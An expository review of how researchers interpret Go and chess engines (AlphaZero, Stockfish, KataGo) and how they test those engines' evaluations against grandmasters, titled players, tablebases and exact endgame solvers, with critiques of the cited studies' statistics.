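In a ko, the players could capture and recapture forever, so the rules forbid an immediate recapture. A player who wants to recapture first makes a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. The value of the ko therefore depends on how many such threats each side has on the rest of the board. The classical theory can't handle these loops, so Müller and Gasser calculate a region twice, once as if Black won every ko and once as if White did. If the two results agree, the ko doesn't matter. In their most complex ko position of one type, the two average values were 77/32 and 76/32 of a point, so a purely local analysis came within 1/32 of a point of the answer.

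Groups of stones can also depend on several regions at once. Müller and Gasser show a board where one missing stone links three regions that would otherwise be separate. Some white stones there die only if Black gets every move in all three. A reviewer looking at each region alone could correctly say that White can safely ignore Black's moves there, but White can't safely ignore them in all three. Shared liberties cause a similar problem when neighbouring groups race to capture each other, because a stone on a shared liberty removes a liberty from both groups.

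Chess positions rarely split into regions at all, since a queen or bishop can act across the whole board. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, measured how much a piece's value depends on its surroundings. They defined the value of piece $x$ in position $P$ as

$$v_x = E(P)-E(P\setminus x)$$

where $E$ is Stockfish 17's evaluation and $P\setminus x$ is the position without the piece. They calculated this for about 12 million pieces from grandmaster games and trained networks to predict it. Networks that knew only the type, colour and square of the piece were wrong by 78 centipawns on average. Adding a summary of the whole board reduced the error to 65.

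The network with board context valued a black bishop on g7 at 453 centipawns in a position where White's pawns on d4, e5 and f4 block its diagonal, and at 950 in one where it takes part in an attack on c3. The network without context valued it at 539 in both. "Black has a strong bishop on g7" is therefore a judgement about most of the board, not just the bishop.

A king attack shows why values of this kind don't add up. Suppose White's queen and knight together threaten a mating attack that raises White's chances from 50% to 90%, but neither piece achieves anything alone. Ignoring material, removing either piece lowers White's chances by 40 percentage points, so the two values add up to 80 points for an attack worth only 40.

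### Shares that always add up

Shapley values, an idea from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this double counting. They add the pieces to an empty board in every possible order and average what each piece contributes when it arrives. In the example the queen contributes nothing if it comes before the knight and 40 points if it comes after, so its share is 20, and so is the knight's. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, used this method to divide up Stockfish 17.1's evaluations. He converted centipawns to White's winning chances $f$ and left both kings on the board, so that

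$$f = 0.5+\sum_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the share of piece $i$ and 0.5 is the value of a board with only the two kings.

Some of the shares match what a player would say. In one position, a white rook has a share of 0.56 for its own side, while a trapped black rook has only 0.32 for its own. In another, a white pawn on f4 has a share that favours Black, because White would have a checkmate on several of the altered boards if the pawn were not there.

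The shares add up to the evaluation by construction, however complicated the position is. In the king attack, neither piece makes a 20-point difference on any actual board. Spinnato warns that a share is an average over many altered boards, so it doesn't give the effect of removing the piece from the real one. Many of those boards could never arise in the game, and he scores as a draw any that the engine can't evaluate.

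He also compared Stockfish with Leela on a position from a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Both engines preferred White, but Stockfish gave the white rook on f6 much more importance than the black queen on h8, while Leela gave the two about equal importance. Two engines can therefore agree on the overall evaluation while weighting the pieces differently, so an expert who confirms that White is better hasn't confirmed either engine's weighting.

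### Rebuilding AlphaZero's value from concepts

Researchers have also tried to rebuild a network's value from parts that players name. McGrath and colleagues fitted the formula

$$v \approx \tanh(w\cdot c+b)$$

to AlphaZero's value head. Here $c$ is a list of concept scores for the position, $w$ the weights given to them, and $b$ a constant. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). It means that concepts add up on a hidden scale and not in the value itself. If an advantage in mobility adds 0.5 on that scale, it raises the value from 0 to 0.46 in a level position, but only from 0.96 to 0.99 when the player is already at 2.

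The researchers chose the weights that minimised the average absolute error on 100,000 positions, and repeated the fit at many stages of training. When the only concepts were the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights came close to the values in chess books after 128,000 training steps. The researchers then used six of Stockfish 8's terms, scaled so that the weights were comparable.

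In the version published in 2022, McGrath and colleagues averaged three training runs. Material and space were the first terms with weights clearly different from zero, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, and their weights didn't grow much until 32,000. Imbalance, which scores combinations such as bishop pairs, had a very small weight at 32,000 steps, but that weight soon fell back to about zero. The 2021 version has broadly the same order, except that space appears late and with a low weight, so it is less certain that space comes early than that material does.

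Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version at 32,000 steps had a solid grasp of material, which the version at 16,000 lacked, and that the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety. This matches the order of the fitted weights fairly well. His qualitative judgement helps to check the numerical result, but it concerns the network's style over many games, not the value it assigns to any one position.

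Neither version's main text reports how much of the variation in AlphaZero's value the fit explains. This is a serious omission, because the weights only show how the formula divides its prediction among the six terms, and they would look much the same whether the formula explained 90% of the variation or 40%. The earlier $r^2$ of 0.75 doesn't answer this, since it measures how well a probe predicted Stockfish's total score, not AlphaZero's value.

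The weights are also hard to interpret individually. A player with extra pieces usually has more mobility too, so part of what mobility contributes may end up in the weight for material. A formula that fits the output well also doesn't have to resemble the network's calculation. The two kinds of evidence partly agree on imbalance, because a linear probe could detect it in early layers but not in the last shared layer.

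### Stockfish's two evaluations

Stockfish 14.1 allowed a better test because it included both a neural evaluation and the older hand-written one, which is by design the sum of 13 terms. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, compared the two evaluations on 100,000 positions. They tested how well a weighted sum of the same 13 terms could reproduce the neural evaluation, and used Shapley values to divide the explained variation among the terms.

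| Term | Share of variation, neural | Share of variation, hand-written |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| All 13 terms | 0.749 | 1.000 |

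Pálsson and Björnsson state that the weighted sum explains less than 50% of the variation in the neural evaluation. The shares in their table should add up to the same figure, but they add up to about 75%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Either way, the sum leaves at least a quarter of the variation unexplained.

The paper concludes that the network puts less weight on material than the hand-written evaluation does. That may be an effect of the part of the neural evaluation that the terms don't explain, because material accounts for 55% of the explained part, close to its 57% share of the hand-written evaluation. The difference in king safety is much clearer, at 8.6% of the hand-written evaluation but only about 2.5% of the explained part of the neural one.

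The network seems to evaluate king safety in its own way, and better than the hand-written code does. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the two evaluations gave a clear advantage to opposite sides, and found that the network was generally better at judging forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote. The hand-written code often overestimated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately. A grandmaster's remark that a king is in no real danger might well agree with the network and disagree with the code labelled "king safety".

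The unexplained quarter or more could have two causes. The network may combine the same 13 terms in a way that a sum can't express, for example by ignoring an exposed king once the queens are off. Or it may use information that none of the terms contains. Fitting a more flexible model to the same 13 numbers would help distinguish these causes. If it explained much more than the sum did, the terms would be adequate and only the addition would be wrong. The static detection of forks and mating attacks suggests that at least part of the gap comes from missing information. Nobody can repeat the comparison on a current Stockfish because its developers removed the hand-written evaluation in 2023, as Sandmann and colleagues point out. Other researchers let language models suggest new parts, such as Press and Golubev's motifs.

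### Atari with and without sente

Go shows more clearly that a label can be true without determining the value. Chen and colleagues built test positions in which it is easy to check that a move is atari, but whether it is also sente depends on the rest of the board.

The endgame notation shows why. Suppose Black's atari threatens to capture stones worth 10 points, White can save them by answering, and the largest move elsewhere is in the region $\{4\mid -4\}$. If White answers, Black plays there and gains 4. If White plays there instead, Black captures and comes out 10 − 4 = 6 ahead. White should answer, so the atari is sente. If the other region were $\{8\mid -8\}$ and the threatened stones were unchanged, answering would leave Black 8 points ahead and ignoring the atari would leave Black only 10 − 8 = 2 ahead, so White should ignore it.

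The test has three kinds of position. In X, move A is an atari that the opponent has to answer, and B is an important move elsewhere. Y is the same board with one stone in a different place, so that A no longer gives atari. In Z, which comes from other games, A is an atari, but the opponent does better by giving up the stones. C is a bad move included for comparison. There are 1,000 pairs of X and Y and 500 Z positions. The table gives KataGo's average win rates with search for the player to move.

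| Position | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (atari, sente) | 48.0% | 52.9% | 1.8% |
| Y (no atari) | 4.6% | 48.6% | 1.1% |
| Z (atari, not sente) | 3.8% | 47.9% | – |

Chen and colleagues selected positions that fit this pattern, so the averages don't show how common such cases are. But they do show that we can infer little about the win rate from knowing that a move is atari. Move A is atari in both X and Z, where the win rates are 48.0% and 3.8%.

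LoGos, a language model trained further on annotated Go comments, labelled A correctly in both X and Y in only 14.6% of the pairs. It called A atari on both boards in 58.1% of the pairs and on neither in 25.8%, so moving the decisive stone usually did not change its answer. It also did worse with larger groups, recognising 69.8% of ataris against two stones and 58.0% of those against five or more.

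The model's choice of moves tended to agree with its labels. When it labelled A as atari in Y, which was false, it preferred A to B 90.8% of the time, compared with 50.0% when it didn't. In Z, where the label was true but the move was bad, the figures were 73.1% and 26.3%. These percentages come from few cases, because Chen and colleagues counted a preference only if the model gave one move a win rate above 50% and the other a win rate below it. That left about 87 positions of type Y and 45 of type Z. They also didn't change the labels to see whether the preferences would change, so they report an association in a single model and not a cause.

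We can infer little about value networks from LoGos's poor recognition. LoGos reads the moves and the board as text, and simple probes detected rule-defined patterns almost perfectly in ELF OpenGo. KataGo separates the three kinds of position by construction, because it supplied the correct answers. But a researcher could use the same design to test a value network, by running it on X and Y without search and checking whether the output of an atari probe and the value of the position after A both fall when the stone moves. Z would then test whether the network, like the language model, overrates an atari that the opponent can ignore. Comments alone couldn't supply this test, because it needs matched boards and a label for each.

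### What true labels can bound, rank or rule out

If regions are independent, local results put limits on the overall result before anyone works out the best order of play. Black can answer every White move in the same region. In the small example he then gets at least 0 in one region and −2 in the other, so with his lead of 2 he can't lose. White can do the same, which limits Black to 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. The true results, 1 and 2, lie inside these limits. Müller and Gasser point out that such limits can be enough to prove a win by half a point in an endgame that a program can't solve completely. Strong players short of time reason this way during tournament games. If the limits prove a win and an engine still gives the loser good chances, a person can show that the engine is wrong.

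Local judgements can also rank whole positions. *The Game Value of Sequential Compounds of Integers and Stars* (2024) states that one game is at least as good as another for a player if replacing the second with the first never gives that player a worse result, whatever else is on the board. An expert who knows that one version of a corner is better for Black in this sense can predict, without judging the rest of the board, that replacing the worse version with the better one won't lower a correct evaluation for Black. Many pairs can't be ranked this way. For example, the region $\{4\mid -4\}$ is better for Black than $\{1\mid -1\}$ if Black moves first, but worse if White does.

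In chess, even an extra pawn doesn't guarantee a better position, as the white pawn on f4 showed. The labels that settle a position's value are mostly those that describe a forced end to the game. If White has a forced checkmate, White's weak pawns and missing rook don't matter, and any evaluation that gives Black a chance is wrong. An exposed king may lower a side's chances on average, and a value network should reflect that average, but an exposed king doesn't limit the value of any particular position.

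In the advice about c8, the reviewer ranks moves within one area, which a reviewer can often do correctly by looking only at the nearby stones. Whether White should defend there at all depends on the largest move elsewhere.

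## Strong players as judges of positions and engines

The advice about c8 can help check an engine only if the reviewer is right, and it is more convincing if other strong players would say the same. Studies that test strong players' judgement are mostly small, and they usually use an engine to determine which answers count as correct.

### Scoring judgements with an engine

The usual way to score a chess move is to ask an engine how much worse it is than the best move:

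$$\text{error} = \left|E(\text{best move})-E(\text{move played})\right|$$

Guid and Bratko used this measure to analyse the play of world champions. It scores only the moves players choose, so a player can score well even if they chose the best move for a bad reason or misjudged who was winning.

Krishnan and Martens (2022), in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, applied the measure to rules that PAL, a program from 1992, had learned from human judgements of single cases. A person gives PAL an example of a pattern, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. PAL alters the example, asks whether the new position still shows the pattern, and revises a logical rule to fit the answers. A person can therefore use PAL to define a fork even if they can only recognise one.

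Krishnan and Martens turned seven of these patterns into rules that suggest moves, and ran them on 325,830 positions from online games. Stockfish 14, looking one move ahead, gave every rule a worse score than moves picked at random. The rule for forks had a total error of 676 centipawns per position, compared with 328 for random moves. This comparison may be unfair to the rules, because the measure adds up the errors of up to three suggestions and gives checkmates an arbitrarily large value. But we should expect poor results from a rule that ignores whether the forking piece can be captured. A strong player who recommends a fork normally means that it works, and PAL's definition leaves this out.

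### Ideas taken from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tested whether four of the world's best grandmasters could learn them. The test used positions that the engine probably understood better than the players did.

Since no one had labels for such ideas, the researchers started from AlphaZero's own preferences. They selected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position they ran the search and compared the line of play it favoured with lines it rated clearly lower. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the activations that separates the two:

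$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the favoured line and a worse line, respectively. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, makes most of the entries zero. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the favoured line must score higher by some margin. Reversing the inequality finds things that the favoured line avoids, such as losing a piece.

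A direction found this way might represent a familiar idea or a quirk of one position. To rule out quirks, Schut and colleagues collected other positions in which the same direction separated the better line from the worse one. They took a version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. This step eliminated 97.6% of the directions. For the remaining directions, 50 passes through a small set of positions brought the earlier version to a level that had taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play.

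To exclude familiar ideas, the researchers tried to rebuild each direction from the main activation patterns in two sets of positions, one from AlphaZero's games and one from human games. They kept a direction only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always fit it more closely, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original directions passed both tests. "New" here means unusual in human games as AlphaZero's network encodes them, so a grandmaster may already know a "new" idea well but seldom have occasion to play it.

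### What the grandmasters learned

The 2023 version, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, thanks the four players by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's main lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles from the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

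| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The puzzles came from positions where even two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so the initial 25% doesn't measure how well grandmasters normally judge positions.

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.12. That is too small if the 13 concepts are treated as the sample, because even the most uniform gains that fit these counts and this average have a standard error of about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, not seven. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is much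 weaker than the published figure implies.

It is also unclear what the players learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first puzzles may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though they think such experienced players do so anyway. Each player's final test contained only concepts that player had studied. Including puzzles from unstudied concepts would have helped, because a player who had only learned to expect strange moves should improve on those too.

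### AlphaZero's moves as the answer key

This study treated the engine as the ground truth and tested the grandmasters against it, which is reasonable for some puzzles. In one, a grandmaster chose the natural move, developing White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, and retreats it to e3 only after Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened the black king. In one continuation, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 and lost if it is not. This claim is concrete enough for anyone to check with another engine. The grandmaster agreed after seeing the analysis, and wrote that AlphaZero's move "is clever as it provokes h6".

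Other puzzles had less definite answers. In a drawn ending where White had a queen and a rook, AlphaZero moved the rook to d1, while the grandmaster wanted to move the king or the rook to e1. The 2023 version lists this puzzle as a failure of the selection method, because White had many other reasonable moves. A player who chose one of them had not necessarily misjudged the position.

In a queen ending, AlphaZero pushed a pawn to g4, which forces a draw at once. The grandmaster accepted that the position was a draw but called the push "Practically definitely a wrong move", because Black could have played on without risk and given White chances to make a mistake. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so its value estimates the result against an equally strong opponent, and all drawing moves are equal by that standard. Some human judgements also take into account the mistakes a human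 opponent is likely to make. A strong player who writes that Black is better may mean that Black would win with correct play, or that most opponents would fail to hold the position as White. If the player means the second, the value from a network trained by self-play could differ from the player's judgement and still be correct.

Sometimes a grandmaster abandoned their first judgement. One chose a bishop sacrifice on h7 that leads only to a draw, while AlphaZero kept White's advantage with a quiet pawn move. After reading the analysis, the grandmaster called the decision to sacrifice "too emotional" and agreed that the quiet move made sense.

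### Whether comments match choices

At every stage the players also summarised their thinking in their own words, so their comments can be compared with the moves they chose. In the final test, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played a different one. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* counts these answers as incorrect and suggests that the players may have overthought the puzzle or fallen back on more familiar strategies.

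Scoring these players' comments would therefore credit them with more knowledge than scoring their moves, and neither score is clearly the right one. A player who mentions a move has at least noticed it, but the mention doesn't show how much weight the player gave it. In these cases, it was evidently too little to determine the player's choice. Go reviewers' remarks about weak groups don't show this weight either, and reviewers seldom have to make a choice that would reveal it.

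Players also sometimes chose AlphaZero's move without seeing the whole plan behind it. In a position where White was a pawn down, one grandmaster correctly advanced a pawn to g4 and understood the general plan of attacking on the kingside. AlphaZero's plan also involved moving the queen to g2, and the player wrote of this idea, "it didn't occur to me". On a later puzzle from the same concept, the player rejected AlphaZero's move, and the researchers concluded that the player hadn't learned the concept, though the first answer alone would have suggested that the player already knew it.

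Players' remarks after seeing the solutions are weaker evidence than their remarks beforehand. The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "very interesting", "very nice" and "something new" after they had learned which moves the engine preferred and followed its analysis. These remarks show that strong players can understand the ideas once they have seen them, but not that the players would have endorsed the ideas independently.

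There may also be a more general limit on what players can report. Krishnan and Martens, citing research going back to Adriaan de Groot in 1946, write that human players choose moves by recognising patterns. If players rely largely on recognition, they may correctly sense that a king is in danger without being able to list everything that makes it so. They could then be partly reconstructing the reasons they give in a comment, and a probe trained on those reasons would miss some of what they saw.

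### Explanations built from motifs

Press and Golubev instead had titled players choose between two explanations of why a position is good. One explanation came from BinProp, their method for finding motifs, which are features written as short yes-or-no programs.

In each round of BinProp, a language model proposes a motif, and the program runs on the 200,000 positions that Stockfish had scored as clearly good or clearly bad. To be accepted, the motif must hold in a larger share of the good positions than of the bad ones, by at least one percentage point. It must also differ from the motifs already accepted. If an earlier motif holds in more than 70% of the good positions where the new one does, BinProp keeps the earlier motif unless the new one better separates good positions from bad. The language model receives the result, often with examples of positions where its proposal failed, and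 makes another proposal. After 100 rounds, the accepted motifs form a library.

To explain why one move is better than another, BinProp compares positions that Stockfish reaches after each move. It selects motifs that tend to hold after the better move but not the worse one, favoring those that separate good from bad positions in general. A language model then turns these motifs into sentences.

A motif can distinguish the two sets of positions by accident. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" is true after the better move and false after the worse one, but does little to explain why Black is better. Press and Golubev therefore added a third set, called nearby negatives. To create these, they follow the better move for several turns and then have the same player make a weaker move that loses the advantage. The resulting position looks much like the good ones, but a motif that explains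 the advantage should no longer hold. The d6 motif fails this test because the pawn is still there.

Each motif is tested on eight good positions, eight bad ones and eight nearby negatives that the language model hasn't seen, and its score is the lowest of the three accuracies. Across 100 test positions from master games, eight language models averaged between 3.1% and 17.3% when they simply proposed motifs for each position, and between 17.4% and 29.6% when they used BinProp. Fable 5 improved the most, from 3.1%, the lowest score without BinProp, to 29.6%, the highest with it.

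These scores are hard to interpret on their own. A program that tossed a coin for every board would average about 35%, because the score is the lowest of three accuracies, each around 50%. Real motifs often score zero because the good positions and the nearby negatives are so alike that a motif holds on all of them. The score is therefore better for comparing motifs than for measuring how much of an advantage they explain.

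Press and Golubev also tested whether motifs with higher scores contain more useful chess knowledge. They drew many sets of ten motifs, fitted one weight per motif to predict Stockfish's evaluations, and used the weighted sum to compare positions after a better and a worse move. Sets with higher scores matched Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66. Because the scores are also based on positions selected using Stockfish, this result shows that the measure is consistent with Stockfish's evaluations. A test with an independent engine would be more convincing.

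They applied the same score to Kim and colleagues' commentary method, which relies on probes for Stockfish 8's evaluation terms. With Fable 5, the commentary method scored 5.1%. In one position it pointed out a centralised knight, whereas BinProp's explanation combined material balance, king safety and the pressure of the attack. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the commentary method, because Fable 5 first had to convert each commentary into programs, and any commentary it couldn't convert faithfully scored zero. But a remark about one well-placed piece would often remain true after the advantage had gone.

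### How far titled players agreed

The judges were nine FIDE Masters, three International Masters, two National Masters and a Candidate Master. They are strong players, but well below the four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas. Each question showed two positions and two explanations from the same language model, one from BinProp and one from direct prompting. The players chose the explanation that better showed why one position was better, without knowing which method or score went with each explanation. The table gives their preferences in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

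| Questions | Choices | Preferred BinProp | Preferred the higher-scoring explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 232 | 59.9 (48.5–70.9) | 60.8 (49.8–71.5) |
| At least 75% of players agreed | 133 | 66.9 (49.6–82.8) | 68.4 (51.4–84.0) |
| All players agreed | 71 | 74.6 (48.4–94.7) | 77.5 (52.9–95.2) |

Two players who answered the same question chose the same explanation 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. If every question were equally difficult and the players answered independently, each player would choose the more popular explanation about 75% of the time ($0.755^2+0.245^2\approx0.63$). The majority of three such players would choose it about 85% of the time, and the majority of five about 90%. Asking several experts would therefore make the labels much more consistent, but it would not correct a mistake that most of them share.

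The players were told which side was better and only had to say why, so the 63% measures their agreement about reasons. They might agree much more often, or less often, about who is winning, but for probes and concept labels the reasons matter most.

Preferences for BinProp are in the expected direction, but all three intervals include 50%. Ten of the 15 players chose it more often than the alternative, and 13 chose the higher-scoring explanation more often. A result of 13 or more out of 15 would be very unlikely by chance if the players had answered unrelated questions. But they answered three partly overlapping sets of questions, so a few questions with an obviously better explanation could have affected many players' results.

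Press and Golubev point out that the preferences are stronger on questions where the players agreed. This looks as though the more reliable judgements favour BinProp, but random variation would produce a similar pattern. Suppose that every player has a 60% chance of choosing BinProp on every question. Three players all choose it 21.6% of the time and all reject it 6.4% of the time, so BinProp wins 77% of the unanimous questions, although no question is any clearer than another. Selecting unanimous answers exaggerates whatever preference already exists. (The players were not answering entirely in this way, since two of them would then have agreed only 52% of the time.)

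The difference between the two explanations' scores is a better guide, because it doesn't depend on the players. On questions with at least 75% agreement, players preferred the higher-scoring explanation in 63.7% of choices when the scores differed by at least 0.25, and in 76.9% when they differed by at least 0.75. The automatic score thus seems to reflect some of the qualities that titled players prefer. BinProp also raised the scores of all eight language models in Go, with motifs such as one comparing how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties. Only chess players took part, so there is no such check on the Go results.

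### Kramnik's assessment of AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues gave Kramnik 100 games from each of three pairings for his earlier comparison of AlphaZero versions from different stages of training. The version at 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the one at 16,000. The version at 64,000 steps beat the one at 32,000 by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws. The published figures for the version at 128,000 steps against the one at 64,000 are 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which add up to only 80 games.

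The results were so lopsided that the stronger version in each pairing was obvious, but Kramnik could describe what it did better. At 16,000 steps, he saw AlphaZero lose material through bad exchanges in complicated positions. At 32,000 steps, he saw a weakness in king safety, with AlphaZero underestimating its opponent's attacks and overestimating its own. The version at 128,000 steps evaluated attacks much more accurately, so it could accept sacrifices, defend, and win with the extra material. He saw less difference between the last two versions in positional play and endgames.

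His order, material before king safety, matches the weights fitted to AlphaZero's value, but the match is not very specific. The weights for threats and mobility increased along with the weight for king safety, so the fit doesn't support singling out king safety as he did. The fitted piece values also didn't settle near the usual ones until 128,000 steps, well after the point at which he credited AlphaZero with a solid grasp of material. Both can be true, since a player can win by roughly knowing what the pieces are worth, but a word like "solid" is vague enough to agree with many different results. He was also the only judge, and a second grandmaster who read the same games might have emphasised something else.

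### Whether tactics came before positional play

Kramnik remarked that AlphaZero seemed to learn tactics before positional play. McGrath and colleagues suggest this is because the policy gives similar probabilities to nearly all moves early in training, so the search spreads out and can't look far ahead. Tactics often pay off within a few moves, while a positional advantage may take much longer to do so.

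To test the remark, Kramnik chose ten sharp openings, such as the Najdorf Sicilian, and ten quiet ones, such as the Berlin Defence. All were supposed to give both sides equal chances. Versions of AlphaZero played 1,000 games from each set, at about a second per move. The table shows the results for the version with more training in each pairing.

| Training steps | Openings | Won (%) | Drawn (%) | Lost (%) | Elo difference |
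|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 against 32,000 | tactical | 82.3 | 13.6 | 4.1 | 365 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | positional | 76.6 | 22.2 | 1.2 | 343 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 | tactical | 53.7 | 33.8 | 12.5 | 152 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 | positional | 37.8 | 58.4 | 3.8 | 123 |

In both pairings, the improvement was slightly larger in tactical openings. Counting draws as half a point, the stronger version scored 89.1% in tactical openings and 87.7% in positional ones in the first pairing, and 70.6% and 67.0% in the second. If all the games were independent, the first difference would be about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance, and the second about 2.6. But the games weren't fully independent, because each set had only ten openings, so one unusual opening could account for much of the difference.

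Draws are another possible explanation. Quiet openings lead to more draws, which bring both sides' scores closer to 50% and reduce the Elo difference, regardless of what the stronger version does better. In the second pairing, 58.4% of the games from positional openings were drawn, compared with 33.8% from tactical ones.

The experiment also doesn't quite test the order in which the skills appeared. If AlphaZero learned tactics first and positional play later, it should eventually go through a period of improving more in quiet openings than in sharp ones. No such period appears by 128,000 steps, although it could come later, since training continued to a million. McGrath and colleagues call the result "circumstantial evidence", and the main text of the version published in 2022 leaves it out. Kramnik may still be right, since he based his remark on the games and not on this experiment. A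 more direct test would give every version of AlphaZero the same positions, some with a single good tactical move and some with a single good positional one, and record when AlphaZero first solves each kind.

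## Cases where strong players and engines disagreed

When a strong player and an engine disagree about a position, only evidence independent of both can show which is right. Such evidence is available for only some positions. In those positions, it can show whether the player's label, the probe or the engine's value was wrong.

### Independent referees

When few pieces are left in a chess game, tablebases can settle which moves are right. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) summarises earlier work that tested Leela against tablebases. More training and deeper search both helped Leela find optimal moves. In some positions, however, the network alone suggested the right move, but a small search replaced it with a wrong one. Some five-piece endings were too hard even for the strongest network with a deep search.

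Nobody can build a tablebase for full-size Go, but exact solvers can handle endgames that split into independent regions. Husna and Müller tested a KataGo network from 2023 against such a solver, using 22 problems from Wolfe and Berlekamp's book. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. They also used a modified version of each problem, in which safe stones separate the regions more clearly. They collected another 126 positions by having the solver play nine of the modified problems to the end. The table shows how often KataGo chose an optimal move.

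| Positions | Network alone (%) | With a search of 100 visits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 58.2 | 73.6 |
| 22 modified problems | 61.8 | 77.3 |
| 126 positions from perfect play | 94.3 | 98.3 |

The last set is easier because many of its positions have several winning moves. With 500 visits per move, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of its matches against the solver from these positions.

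A larger search didn't reliably help. As Husna and Müller raised the limit from 100 to 102,400 visits, the strong network's share of correct moves first rose and then fell. In one problem, KataGo chose a winning move after 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. Its win rates for the losing moves stayed high throughout, so they didn't distinguish those moves from the winning ones. In another problem only one move wins, and KataGo never settled on it. It gave every move less than a 40% chance of winning, although the correct value for the winning move was 100%.

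KataGo often chose a simple capture over a slightly more valuable move in a long corridor. Someone who has learned Wolfe and Berlekamp's theory can calculate the difference region by region, so in these endgames they can use a set of local judgements to correct the engine.

Where no exact solver applies, the usual way to settle a disagreement is a much deeper search. KataGo's opening books for the 9×9 board, which store the results of very long searches, give some idea of how stable such evaluations are. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), the new edition contains about 70% more data. The great majority of lines that counted as draws still do, and the values of many bad moves have moved closer to 0% or 100%, but the evaluation of some variations has changed a lot since the 2024 edition.

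A deeper search by the same engine can also repeat the engine's mistakes, as it did in the problem that KataGo never solved. Playing the position out against an opponent other than that engine avoids this, but the result shows only what happened between those two players, who may both have made mistakes.

### Moves that surprised strong players

The most famous disagreement comes from the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. On move 37 AlphaGo, playing Black, made a shoulder hit, placing a stone diagonally above a white one, on the fifth line from the edge. Players normally made shoulder hits on the fourth line, because one on the fifth seemed to give the opponent too much territory along the side. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* describes the move as a complete surprise to Lee and the commentators, and people still discuss it as an example of knowledge that only a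 machine had. AlphaGo won the game.

The figure usually quoted for this move, one in 10,000, was AlphaGo's estimate of the probability that a human would play it. It does not measure the value of the position.

AlphaGo's win is weaker evidence for move 37 than the move's fame suggests. AlphaGo won four of the five games, so it would probably have won this one after an ordinary move too. The result shows that the move wasn't a losing mistake, but not that it was better than the alternatives. To test that, a researcher would have to compare a stronger engine's values after move 37 with its values after the moves professionals expected. The human judgement is also vague, because someone can be surprised by a move without thinking it loses points.

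This case suggests that labels can be wrong even when nearly all players agree on them. The Go Teaching Ladder's reviewers wrote almost all of their reviews before professionals began to copy moves like this one. If they disapproved of shoulder hits on the fifth line, asking more reviewers would not have corrected the labels.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* describes a chess position in which White has been attacking on the kingside. The researchers say most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to c1, to begin regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. The researchers call this the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The benefit is slow to appear, and the line they print runs for seven more moves before they conclude that White is better.

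This is weaker evidence than a tablebase result or even a won game. The line comes from AlphaZero's own search, so the same engine proposed and evaluated the plan. The researchers also don't report how many players they asked about the rook capture, if any. The position shows that AlphaZero's long-term plans can differ from what experts expect of human players, but another engine would have to confirm that the plan is better.

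### Circular groups in Go

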